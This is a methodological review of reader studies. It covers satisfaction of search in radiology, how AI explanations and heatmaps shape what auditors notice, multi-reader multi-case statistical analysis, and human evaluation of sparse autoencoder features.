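To measure search time more precisely, Hollingworth and colleagues hid faint photographs of faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 people with no radiological training to find them. Each scene had three versions, one with a conspicuous face, one with a faint face and one with both, and each participant saw only one of the three. The researchers subtracted the time participants took to report a face, to leave only the time they spent searching.

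Participants found 58.3% of the faint faces when these were alone and 48.1% when the scene also contained a conspicuous face. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had already found the conspicuous one. Participants who searched longer after a first find tended to show a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect.

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version and had a larger drop in detection rate, from 68.5% to 50.0%. Both groups searched images of forests, not X-rays, under a time limit that may have encouraged them to stop early. The researchers also compared detection rates rather than ROC curves, so part of the drop could be due to participants' reluctance to click when they were unsure they saw a face.

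Stopping early is unlikely to be the only cause. Adamo and colleagues describe evidence for two others. A first find may make readers more likely to notice similar things and overlook different ones, or it may take up attention and memory they need to find the next one. Adamo and colleagues favour these explanations over early stopping, but their review predates the forest experiment. All three could affect someone reading a heatmap. An auditor who has just found a chest drain might look for other medical equipment and overlook a tag in the corner, much as a list of likely diagnoses can narrow a doctor's thinking.

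### When a computer points to the first finding

A computer prompt that marks a suspicious spot resembles a heatmap more closely than an added nodule does. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested whether such prompts would free readers to look for other findings in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. Sixteen observers read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and a simulated computer aid marked every nodule without error.

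The prompts helped observers find nodules, but the average AUC for the native abnormalities was still lower when there was a nodule (0.65, compared with 0.68 without one). This loss did not differ significantly from that in an earlier experiment without prompts. Observers also seemed to use a stricter threshold than in the earlier studies (P = .052). The investigators interpret this as a possible sign that observers searched less for anything the computer had not marked. However, the earlier studies had different observers. Within the 2007 experiment, a prompt appeared whenever there was a nodule, so their effects cannot be separated.

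*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reports a more favourable result. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT examinations. This time the study tested how well they found nodules, and the investigators varied whether the scans also contained other abnormalities. These did not make readers worse at finding nodules. When readers returned for a session with computer prompts, they found nodules much more accurately and were no worse at detecting the other abnormalities.

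Satisfaction of search may not have appeared because the nodules were so hard to see. Readers found so few of them, even in scans with nothing else wrong, that another abnormality could hardly have reduced the number further. But the result for prompts is evidence that pointing to one thing does not always make people miss another.

In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked observers' eyes and found that those who received computer prompts searched less of the image. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, obtained a similar result with explanations. They showed people pictures of chocolate moulds, each containing 81 bars, one of which might have a small fracture. Participants saw whether a simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the place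 that had supposedly led the AI to classify it as faulty.

The table shows how often the 30 participants in the second of two experiments gave the wrong answer.

| Type of trial | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, box on the fracture | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI right, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI missed the fracture, so no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. A misplaced box nearly doubled the error rate, but the overall rate still fell from 24.3% to 12.5% because correct boxes were much more common.

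When a box was on an intact bar, the AI's verdict was still correct, so participants could have answered correctly by accepting it. Many seem to have looked in the box, seen a perfect bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes, and the share of trials in which they looked at the fracture fell from 74.9% to 53.6%. This 21-point fall is close to the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the additional errors were probably search errors. Radiologists reading chest X-rays, by contrast, usually look at the abnormalities they miss. They know where abnormalities tend to occur, whereas a fracture could be on almost any chocolate bar.

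Müller and colleagues did not test satisfaction of search itself. Each mould had at most one fracture, so a misplaced box drew participants to a spot with no fracture, not to a genuine first finding. The experiment shows that an explanation can draw people away from the rest of an image, but it does not show that a correct explanation of one flaw makes them miss another.

### Giving credit for each finding

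Ordinary ROC analysis treats each case as either positive or negative. This works badly when a case contains several faults, because a reader who finds only one, or who suspects the case for a mistaken reason, gets the same credit as someone who finds them all. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* notes the same limitation for software that searches scans for nodules, because a scan-level score doesn't reflect how many nodules the scan contains.

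In a free-response study, readers mark each place where they think something is wrong, such as a false step in a written rationale, and say how confident they are. The investigators decide in advance how close a mark must be to an actual error to count as a hit.

| Rationale | False steps | Steps the reader marks | Hits | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
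| C | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | None | None | 0 | 0 |

If the investigators score whole rationales, the reader gets a perfect score for flagging the three that contain a false step and accepting the one that doesn't. Free-response scoring shows that the reader found three of the five false steps and made one false mark, or 0.25 false marks per rationale. It also shows that in rationale A the reader found the mistake in step 2 but missed the one in step 7. This could be satisfaction of search, or the mistake in step 7 might just be harder to spot. To tell which, the investigators would need to test a version of the rationale with step 2 corrected.

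Investigators can plot a curve of hits against false marks per case by counting only the marks above a confidence cutoff and then lowering the cutoff. The curve has no fixed endpoint, because a reader can keep adding false marks, so investigators need a rule for summarising it. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* averages sensitivity at seven false-positive rates, from one-eighth to eight per scan. Investigators can instead estimate how often readers rate a real fault higher than their most confident false mark on a fault-free case, giving unmarked faults the lowest possible rating.

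These scores are not interchangeable with an ordinary AUC. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on detecting lung cancer, lists location-based scores from 0.40 to 0.82 in studies of chest X-rays, and ordinary AUCs from 0.85 to 0.93. The figures come from different studies, but we should expect some gap because readers get no credit under location-based scoring when they suspect the right X-ray but mark the wrong spot.

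Investigators can score locations this way for explanations of images or text. But a flaw in a model's behaviour has no single location, so a correct finding must name the cue, such as "relies on the hospital tag". Someone who does not know which study condition the reader was in should decide whether a vaguer answer, such as "looks at the corners", counts.

### A test with two planted flaws

No study of explanations appears to have repeated the added-nodule experiment using flaws in a model, so the claim that explanations cause satisfaction of search is still a hypothesis. Explanations could also make people search more. A nodule gives a radiologist little reason to expect a broken rib, but an auditor who learns that a model relies on chest drains may reasonably suspect that it uses other shortcuts and search harder for them.

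To find out, investigators could train a few dozen versions of the pneumothorax model. All would rely on chest drains, and half would also rely on a hospital tag. As with any planted flaw, they would first check that each model behaves as intended. Then they would prepare two packets of 12 X-rays for each model, with the model's labels and heatmaps.

| Part of the packet | Drain revealed | Drain not revealed |
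|---|---|---|
| Eight shared X-rays | No drains, some hospital tags | The same eight |
| Four other X-rays | Drains, which the heatmaps highlight | No drains, and the heatmaps highlight part of the lung |
| What investigators score | Reports about the tag | Reports about the tag |

All the evidence about the tag is in the shared X-rays, so it is the same in both packets, just as the native abnormality is the same in both versions of a chest X-ray. The heatmaps come from the models themselves, and only the choice of X-rays determines whether readers can discover the drain flaw. If a reader reports that a model relies on the tag when it does not, that counts as a false alarm. The investigators could swap the two flaws in another set of models, so that the result does not depend on tags being easier or harder to notice than drains.

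Each reader should see only one packet per model, because what they learn about the drains would carry over to the other packet. Half the readers would get the packet that reveals the drain and half would get the other one, and the groups would swap from model to model. Hollingworth and colleagues balanced their forest scenes in much the same way.

Readers also need to know what they are looking for. *How did I miss that?*, an article on unexpected findings in radiology, points out that satisfaction of search concerns targets the reader is trying to find. If an auditor was told to look only for medical equipment, missing the tag would be a different kind of mistake. The simplest solution is to give everyone the same list of possible shortcuts, including several that none of the models use. The list makes the task easier than a real audit, where nobody has one, but without it readers would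 learn about tags from the first few models and search differently afterwards.

The instructions should not hint at how many flaws to expect. In *Great expectations*, two groups given slightly different instructions found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of the time), but the measured effect of finding a first target differed significantly between the groups. The effect depends on how well people find a target that appears alone, and instructions can change that too.

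Readers should decide when to finish, since stopping early may be part of the effect. The investigators would record how long each reader spends on the eight shared X-rays, because total time could stay the same while readers study the drains and neglect the rest. A separate group could be required to view every shared X-ray for a fixed period. If revealing the drain worsened performance only among readers who chose their own pace, early stopping would be the likely cause. Nobody should interrupt readers to ask what they have found so far, because interruptions also reduced accuracy in the 1991 experiment.

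*Salience.* A bright patch may distract readers whether or not it reveals a flaw, so the lung patches in the comparison packet should match the drain patches in size and brightness. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people relied less on a mistaken AI when the explanation made its mistake more conspicuous, although only 15 people saw the most conspicuous version. The investigators could also make the drain patches fainter for some readers, to test whether conspicuous patches that bring this benefit also make readers miss other flaws. The tag should be moderately hard to spot, so that readers in the comparison group find it perhaps half to three-quarters of the time. If they rarely found it, the study could miss a real effect, as may have happened with the nodules in the CT experiment by Schartz and colleagues.

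Readers would list every shortcut they suspect, however weakly, rate each from 0 to 100, and then say which they would include in an audit report. A shortcut they do not list would count as 0. A lower AUC for the tag would mean that revealing the drain had made readers less accurate at detecting the tag. If the AUC holds but readers report the tag less often for both kinds of model, they have either raised their threshold for reporting it or searched less. Viewing times can help distinguish these two explanations.

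The analysis should include every reader, even those who did not notice the drain. Keeping only the readings in which someone found the drain first discards the readings where the tag was easiest to see. In the forest experiment, a similar restriction made the loss appear to be 12 percentage points (58.3% against 46.2%). After correcting for the selection, Hollingworth and colleagues expected 55.4% if the first face had no effect, so the loss from 55.4% to 46.2% was about 9 points.

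If the test found an effect, researchers could use the same packets to test remedies. Adamo and colleagues report that checklists have not helped radiologists and that contrast dye, which makes some areas of a scan stand out, made satisfaction of search worse. In laboratory tasks, people missed fewer targets when the first one disappeared after they found it. Software for auditing models could do the same by hiding the drain heatmaps once the reader has reported the drain.

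## Statistical analysis with many readers and many cases

A fully crossed study produces one score for each reader under each condition. The difference between the conditions' average scores is easy to calculate, but it is harder to estimate how much that difference might change with new readers and new cases, because the scores are not independent. All the readers judged the same cases, so a few unusually easy or misleading ones can shift everyone's score at once.

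In Van Dyke's MRI study, five radiologists read cinematic and spin-echo images of the same 114 patients. Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, use the study to demonstrate a free software package for analysing reader studies. The table shows each radiologist's AUC, which the software estimated by fitting a smooth "binormal" ROC curve to the ratings.

| Reader | Cinematic | Spin-echo | Difference |
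|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.951 | +0.018 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.935 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.928 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 1.000 | +0.030 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.945 | +0.112 |
| Average | 0.911 | 0.952 | +0.041 |

Spin-echo images did better on average, but more than half of the advantage comes from reader 5.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed the standard model for such data in 1995. It divides the AUC of reader *j* under condition *i* into five parts:

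AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which the investigators want to estimate.
- Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, which raises or lowers their AUC equally under every condition.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the reader's own response to the condition. Reader 5, for example, seems to gain more from spin-echo images than reader 3 does.
- εᵢⱼ is error. It covers whatever would change if the same reader judged a new sample of cases, or the same cases on another day.

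The condition is a fixed factor, and the two reader terms are random. Hillis and Schartz show that the variance of (τR) is half the variance of readers' true gains, the gains they would show over a very large number of cases. In Van Dyke's data, the variance of (τR) is about 0.0003. If that estimate is right, the true gains of 95% of similar radiologists would fall between about −0.01 and +0.09. In a study of explanations, the same term describes how much readers differ in their response to a heatmap.

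Because readers share cases, the errors in this model are correlated, whereas an ordinary analysis of variance assumes they are independent. The model needs three covariances to describe the correlation.

| Quantity | Conditions compared | Readers compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance | Same | Same | 0.001079 |
| Cov1 | Different | Same | 0.000313 |
| Cov2 | Same | Different | 0.000312 |
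| Cov3 | Different | Different | 0.000194 |

Cov3 reflects how easy the sample of cases is for all readers under both conditions. Cov1 and Cov2 include this too, but Cov1 also reflects how well the cases happen to suit a particular reader, and Cov2 also reflects anything about the cases that favours one condition, such as a set of X-rays with unusually clear heatmaps. The gap between Cov2 and Cov3 therefore measures how much the choice of cases can shift the difference between conditions for all readers together.

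The software guide's formula labels Cov2 "same test, same reader". This is a misprint, because two errors with the same test and the same reader are the same error. The guide's own text and Hillis and Schartz both give the correct definition, same test and different readers.

The software can estimate the covariances with a method called the jackknife. It removes one case, recalculates all ten AUCs, puts the case back and repeats this for every case. If removing a case tends to move two AUCs in the same direction, their errors are positively correlated.

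### Testing the difference

The test compares the difference between conditions with the amount of variation that readers and cases would produce anyway:

F = MS(T) / [MS(T:R) + r(Cov2 − Cov3)]

MS(T), the mean square for the condition, is the number of readers *r* times half the squared difference between the two averages, or 5 × 0.0406² / 2 = 0.004114. MS(T:R) is half the variance of the five readers' differences, which is 0.000948. The last term, which adds the uncertainty from the shared cases, is 5 × (0.000312 − 0.000194), or about 0.000589.

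F is therefore 0.004114 / 0.001537 = 2.68, which gives p = 0.13. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.001537 / 5) = 0.0248, and the 95% interval runs from −0.014 to 0.095. The results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage for spin-echo images.

Estimates of Cov2 and Cov3 are noisy, and the estimate of Cov2 is sometimes smaller than that of Cov3. The test then sets the difference to zero, so that accounting for variation among cases can't make a result look more precise than it would if the test accounted only for the readers' disagreement.

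### Fixed cases, fixed readers and the choice of endpoint

If an investigator treats the cases as fixed, the last term drops out of the denominator, and the standard error for the same data falls from 0.0248 to √(2 × 0.000948 / 5), or 0.0195. With two conditions, this analysis is the same as a paired t-test on the readers' scores. Researchers who calculate one accuracy score per participant and then run a t-test are therefore treating their cases as fixed, even if they don't intend to.

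With only five readers, the smaller standard error brings little benefit. The analysis estimates all of the variation from five differences, so it has 4 degrees of freedom instead of 10.5, and its 95% interval requires a larger multiplier. The p-value falls only from 0.13 to 0.11.

Smith and Hillis also analyse the empirical AUC, which is calculated by counting pairs of cases instead of fitting a curve. The difference in empirical AUC is 0.044. The table compares the empirical and binormal measures. Its binormal results with fixed cases or fixed readers follow from Hillis and Schartz's formulas.

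| Analysis | Conclusion covers | Binormal AUC: standard error | p | Empirical AUC: standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | New readers and new cases | 0.0248 | 0.13 | 0.0207 | 0.05 |
| Cases fixed | New readers, these cases | 0.0195 | 0.11 | 0.0148 | 0.04 |
| Readers fixed | These readers, new cases | 0.0223 | 0.07 | 0.0187 | 0.02 |

The p-value of "0.05" when both readers and cases are treated as random is 0.052 before rounding, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold. Hillis and Schartz ask investigators to state which of the three conclusions they are drawing and why, and complain that investigators often don't.

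The result differs again for sensitivity. If a rating of 3 or more counts as positive, average sensitivity is 82.2% with cinematic images and 92.0% with spin-echo images. The difference of 9.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.8 to 17.8 and a p-value of 0.02, even when both readers and cases are treated as random. This is consistent with the result for the binormal AUC, because the radiologists may have used a lower threshold for suspecting a dissection on spin-echo images.

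An investigator who saw all these results before choosing an endpoint could report a significant advantage for spin-echo images or no significant difference, and defend either choice. The investigator could even justify changing the method after the fact, because Reader 4 separated the spin-echo cases so well that the fitted curve had an area of exactly 1, and the software displays a warning that suggests an empirical curve instead. Before collecting data, investigators should therefore write down the endpoint, how they will estimate it, and what they will do if a curve doesn't fit, and those studying explanations should do the same.

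### Why extra readers cannot replace cases

The variance of the difference between two conditions follows from the model in three steps.

1. Subtract one reader's AUC in the first condition from their AUC in the second. Their general skill Rⱼ cancels, and the variance of what remains is 2[var(TR) + var(error) − Cov1], where var(TR) is the variance of (τR).
2. Compare the differences of two readers. Because they share cases, the differences have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3).
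3. Average the differences over J readers. The average contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J².

The result is:

variance of the difference = (2/J)[var(TR) + var(error) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

As J grows, every term in this expression shrinks towards zero except the last, so the total approaches a floor of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). The table uses Van Dyke's estimates to show how the standard error would change if more radiologists read the same 114 patients.

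| Readers | Standard error, cases random | Standard error, cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0248 | 0.0195 |
| 10 | 0.0206 | 0.0138 |
| 20 | 0.0182 | 0.0097 |
| 50 | 0.0165 | 0.0062 |
| 200 | 0.0157 | 0.0031 |
| Unlimited | 0.0154 | 0 |

Going from 50 readers to 200 halves the standard error when cases are fixed but barely changes it when cases are random. With five readers the two columns are fairly close, so the distinction can seem like a technicality in a small radiology study. With 200 readers, ignoring variation among cases gives a standard error one fifth the size of the one that applies to new cases. Explanation studies with hundreds of crowdworkers and a handful of items have this problem.

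Only more cases can lower the floor on the standard error. The error variance and the covariances fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. Five radiologists reading 456 patients would have a standard error of about 0.0156, almost the same as 200 radiologists reading 114, with a tenth as many readings. The 95% interval would still be about a fifth wider with five radiologists, because so few readers give a poor estimate of how much readers vary. More cases also can't reduce the variance that comes from readers responding differently to the conditions.

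The floor depends on what the investigators compare. Hillis and Schartz expect Cov2 and Cov3 to be nearly equal when two conditions are very similar. Dividing each covariance by the error variance gives a correlation. In 20 earlier analyses that they cite, the two correlations differed by no more than 0.02, compared with 0.13 in Van Dyke's data. The 20 analyses all reused data from two original studies, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent studies would.

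A label with a heatmap and the same label without one are fairly similar conditions, so the floor may be low. A heatmap and a written rationale could each work well on different cases, which would raise the floor. Hillis and Schartz note that researchers rarely publish their variance and covariance estimates. Explanation researchers who published theirs would help others plan their studies.

If different readers work under each condition, adding readers still can't reduce the variance of the difference below 2(Cov2 − Cov3), but differences in readers' general skill no longer cancel out. With Van Dyke's estimates, two separate groups of five radiologists would give a standard error of 0.0308, compared with 0.0248 for one group of five working under both conditions.

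Giving every reader their own cases removes the floor, because each additional reader adds new cases. Smith and Hillis illustrate this by relabelling Van Dyke's data as if each radiologist had read a different 114 patients. For the empirical AUC, the standard error is 0.0148, the same as in the analysis with fixed cases, but the conclusion now extends to new patients. However, a real study of this kind would need 570 patients with a verified diagnosis. An online study of explanations can come close to this design by drawing a new random set of cases for each participant, if it has a large pool of cases with known answers.

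### Other methods and when they suit explanation data

The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, which dates from 1992, starts from individual cases. For each reader and condition, it gives every case a "pseudovalue", calculated from the AUC with and without that case:

pseudovalue = N × AUC with all N cases − (N − 1) × AUC without this case

Suppose a reader's AUC is 0.900 with all 114 cases and 0.899 without one of them. That case's pseudovalue is 114 × 0.900 − 113 × 0.899, or 1.013. The pseudovalue is above 0.900 because the case raised the reader's AUC. The investigators then run an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues with condition, reader and case as factors. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, used this procedure, leaving out each of its 56 cases in turn.

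*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods for receiver operating characteristic* (2005) showed that the F statistics of the two methods have the same form, although the models look very different. In a fully crossed study, the two methods are equivalent if both use the same AUC estimates and the Obuchowski–Rockette model takes its covariances from the jackknife. The case-by-case version makes the floor easier to understand, because there Cov2 − Cov3 equals the variance of the condition-by-case interaction divided by the number of cases. The interaction is large if, for example, heatmaps help a lot on some X-rays and do harm on others.

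Most statisticians now start from the Obuchowski–Rockette model. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, part of an online textbook, recommends it for free-response studies and more complicated designs. The original derivation covered only fully crossed studies, but *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data* (2014) provided a basis for extending it to other study designs.

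In 2007, Gallas and two colleagues instead used U-statistics, which are averages over all possible pairs or larger groups of observations. The empirical AUC is a U-statistic because it averages the scores from every pairing of a wrong output with a right one. Two such pairs may share the wrong output, the right output, the reader, or some combination of these, and the more they share, the more their scores vary together. The method estimates the effect of each kind of overlap without bias. It works even if readers judged different blocks of cases or skipped some, but only for the empirical AUC, whereas the jackknife works for any score. DeLong's method, a third way of estimating the covariances, requires both the empirical AUC and a fully crossed design.

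Mixed-effects logistic regression analyses individual answers instead of a score for each reader. It predicts the log odds that reader *j* answers case *k* correctly under condition *i*:

log odds = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + Cₖ + (τC)ᵢₖ

Here Cₖ is how easy the case is in general, and (τC)ᵢₖ is how much a condition helps or hurts on that case. When the same cases appear under both conditions, Cₖ largely cancels from the comparison, just as a reader's general skill does. The floor comes from (τC)ᵢₖ. Many researchers include only Cₖ, called a random intercept for cases in statistical software, and assume that they have dealt with variation among cases, but without (τC)ᵢₖ their intervals will usually be too narrow for new cases.

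The right method depends on what readers did.

| Data from the explanation study | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Suspicion ratings, every reader judges every case | Obuchowski–Rockette with any of the three covariance methods |
| Suspicion ratings, blocks of cases or missing answers | Obuchowski–Rockette with jackknife or U-statistic covariances |
| Marks at particular locations | Obuchowski–Rockette with the jackknife |
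| Accept-or-reject answers, many readers with a few cases each | Mixed-effects logistic regression |

The last row describes most online studies. A participant who sees twelve outputs, two of them wrong, can only have a sensitivity of 0%, 50% or 100%, and an AUC based on two wrong outputs is hardly more informative. A regression combines the answers of all participants and can adjust for their experience. Fitting one regression to the right outputs and another to the wrong ones keeps sensitivity and specificity separate. But this approach can't separate discrimination from threshold as well as an analysis of ratings can, and with very few cases it can barely estimate the condition-by-case term.

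Investigators can use different methods for different endpoints. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a recent reader study, used the Obuchowski–Rockette model for the AUC and mixed-effects models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

On real data, the choice among the main methods seems to matter less than earlier choices, such as whether to fit a curve. For the empirical AUC in Van Dyke's data, the jackknife, DeLong's method and U-statistics all give p-values between 0.051 and 0.052. With the binormal AUC, the p-value rises to 0.13. In *Multireader, multicase receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Obuchowski applied five methods to three published studies and found a similar pattern. Results depended heavily on whether the analysis fitted a curve and whether it treated readers as random. A hierarchical model sometimes found significant differences that the other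 methods did not, and a modified form of the jackknife also occasionally led to different conclusions. Obuchowski also warns against expecting too much of a study with five or six readers when readers vary greatly.

Methods can agree and still be wrong, so statisticians also test them on simulated data. They generate ratings for two conditions that don't differ and count how often a method reports a difference at the 5% level. Hillis (2023) points out in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* that earlier simulations gave the two conditions the same average AUC but let them differ in other ways. He explains how to simulate conditions that are identical in every respect. Explanation researchers could run such a simulation with their own numbers of readers and cases before relying on a method.

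### What the ChestAId analysis covers

In the ChestAId experiment, 220 physicians judged eight chest X-rays with either local or global explanations. The investigators fitted mixed-effects models to the individual answers. Their article lists the experimental factors and physician characteristics in the models but leaves other details to an appendix, and it does not say whether X-rays were a random factor. A random effect for physicians would extend the conclusions to other physicians. The conclusions would extend to other X-rays only if the models also let the advantage of local explanations vary between X-rays. Without evidence of that, it is safest to read the p-values as applying to new physicians judging these same eight X-rays.

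The standard errors printed beside the accuracy figures account for even less of the uncertainty. For wrong advice with local explanations, the article reports an accuracy of 23.6% with a standard error of 1.02 points. This accuracy is based on 191 answers, which would give a standard error of about 3.1 points even if all the answers were independent. The printed standard errors for this and the other groups match the result of dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 1,735, the total number of answers in the experiment. This apparent error does not affect the p-values, which come from the regression models. But anyone who used the printed standard errors to compare local and global explanations when the advice is wrong would get a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

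The article reports counts for each X-ray, which allows a rough check with X-rays as the random factor. The sample for this check is the eight differences between local and global explanations, one for each X-ray. The table compares this check with an analysis that treats all the answers as independent.

| Advice | Local minus global, answers independent (95% interval) | Local minus global, X-rays random (95% interval) |
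|---|---|---|
| Correct | +7.5 points (4.1 to 10.8) | +7.2 points (1.2 to 13.3) |
| Incorrect | −2.5 points (−10.7 to 5.7) | −3.4 points (−12.9 to 6.1) |

The estimates differ slightly because the second analysis gives every X-ray equal weight. The advantage of local explanations with correct advice is still significant (p = 0.03), but its interval is almost twice as wide, and the true advantage could be as small as 1 point. Unlike a full model, this analysis does not treat physicians as a separate source of variation.

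The eight differences for correct advice range from −2 to +18 points. Chance variation in the physicians' answers would explain only about a third of the variance in these differences. The rest suggests that the true advantage varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of about 6 points, though eight X-rays give only a rough estimate. If so, the standard error of the average advantage, when generalized to new X-rays, could not fall below about 2 points with these eight images, however many physicians took part.

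### What the GPT-4 analysis covers

In a study with 101 radiologists and 20 cases, Spitzer and colleagues compared formats of GPT-4 output. For their main analysis, they calculated each radiologist's accuracy over the 20 cases, then compared the groups with t-tests and an ordinary regression. This treats the cases as fixed, so the 12.2-point gain from step-by-step explanations is an estimate for new radiologists reading the same 20 cases.

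The estimate is also specific to these GPT-4 outputs. Spitzer and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.7, which introduces some randomness, so a second run could have produced different diagnoses. Every radiologist in a group saw the same output for a given case, so if GPT-4 happened to be wrong in one format and right in another, the error affected the whole group and added to the gap between Cov2 and Cov3.

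In a secondary test, Spitzer and colleagues compared GPT-4 alone in the two formats, and it was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step than in the standard format. The 20 cases were the only observations in this test, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.705), so GPT-4 might well have done better in the standard format on another 20 cases. The comparison between the two groups of radiologists partly depends on which format was right more often, but its p-value is 0.040 because it treats the cases as given.

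The published intervals are enough to calculate how much variation among cases would make each result nonsignificant at the 5% level. The 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step explanations over the standard output has a standard error of about 3.5 points from variation among radiologists. It would no longer be significant if variation among cases added a standard error of just over 1 point. If the advantage varied from case to case as widely as it seems to have done in the ChestAId experiment, 20 cases would add about 1.3 points, which is enough to remove significance. The 12.2-point gain over no support would remain significant unless variation among cases added about 5 points.

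Spitzer and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model "to control for heterogeneity across physicians and tasks", and report that its results were consistent with the main ones. That is reassuring if the model let the effect of each format vary from case to case. If it included only the general difficulty of each case, it did not address the problem. They do not say in the article which model they fitted, but they have published their data and code, so other researchers can fit one that lets the effect of each format vary by case.

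## Human judgment of features inside neural networks

The readers described so far have mostly judged a model's outputs. Interpretability researchers also ask people to judge features, the directions in a network's internal activity that sparse autoencoders find. A single autoencoder can yield tens of thousands of unlabeled features. Each feature activates on only some inputs, and researchers usually call it interpretable if a person can see what those inputs have in common.

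### Rating, predicting and finding the intruder

The simplest task is to rate the inputs that activate a feature. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two language models as raters. They saw the 15 text excerpts that most strongly activated a feature and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the excerpts shared a theme. People can do the same task, but high ratings are weak evidence here too.

In a prediction task, the reader studies excerpts that activate a feature, then predicts which of several new excerpts will also activate it. Researchers establish the reference standard by running each new excerpt through the network and checking whether the feature activates. Some versions replace the studied excerpts with a written description. A low score in these versions may mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the description is bad.

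In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid descriptions by showing readers four excerpts that activate the feature and one that does not, and asking them to find the intruder. Here is an invented trial, with the highlighted words in bold.

| Excerpt | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | They ate at a **round** table near the window |
| 2 | The probe photographed a **circular** crater |
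| 3 | She had **signed** the lease on Monday |
| 4 | Sew the **round** badge onto the sleeve |
| 5 | The lamp stands on a **circular** base |

The intruder is excerpt 3, and the reader can pick it without putting the pattern into words. A reader who guesses is right 20% of the time, and over ten trials on one feature would get five or more right only about 3% of the time. Ten trials are therefore enough to separate a very clear feature from a meaningless one, but not to measure precisely how clear a feature is. If a reader's long-run accuracy is 65%, the standard error of a ten-trial score is 15 percentage points.

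Paulo and Belrose take all four activating excerpts from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. The intruder activates other features, and the researchers highlight random words in it so that it does not stand out for having no highlights.

The highlighting can still reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the intruder task on a model that predicts protein structures, with stretches of 33 amino acids as the excerpts. They centred each genuine stretch on the point where the feature was most active, so its middle was always highlighted. When they highlighted random positions in the intruder, a rule that picked the stretch with an unhighlighted middle scored 80.4% without using the amino acids. Copying the highlight pattern from another genuine stretch reduced the rule's score to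 20.4%. Random highlights in text could leave a similar clue, because they are scattered, while features often activate on several adjacent words.

### Earlier experiments with images

Paulo and Belrose's methods have precedents in vision research. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two images would strongly activate a unit in an image classifier, so chance accuracy was 50%. People first saw either photographs that activated the unit or synthetic images optimised to activate it. They chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images.

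Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of task in 2023 to compare nine vision models. They collected more than 120,000 responses on 767 units and found that larger models, and models trained on more data, were no easier to interpret. The number of responses makes each model's score fairly precise, but any conclusion about the effect of scale depends on only nine models.

### Human evaluations of sparse autoencoder features

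Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A study that showed only those excerpts would have made the features look clearer. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, did the same task, and its scores for the 56 features correlated with the human scores at about 0.85. In a check on 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, while the language model's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person did only three to five trials per feature, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 may be noise. The readers were experts in these features, and other people might find fewer of them clear.

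In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that discourages an autoencoder from splitting one concept across several features. They used GPT-5-mini to score the features and recruited three annotators from a university to check its scoring. For each of 30 features, the annotators read the activating excerpts, summarized the pattern in a sentence, and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's.

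Agreement on whole features was weaker. The correlation between an annotator's feature scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. The annotators disagreed with GPT-5-mini on only 10, 15 and 11 of their 450 predictions, but one prediction changes a feature's score by almost 7 points. Average scores for these types of autoencoder were already about 92%, so a dozen disagreements can change the ranking of many features.

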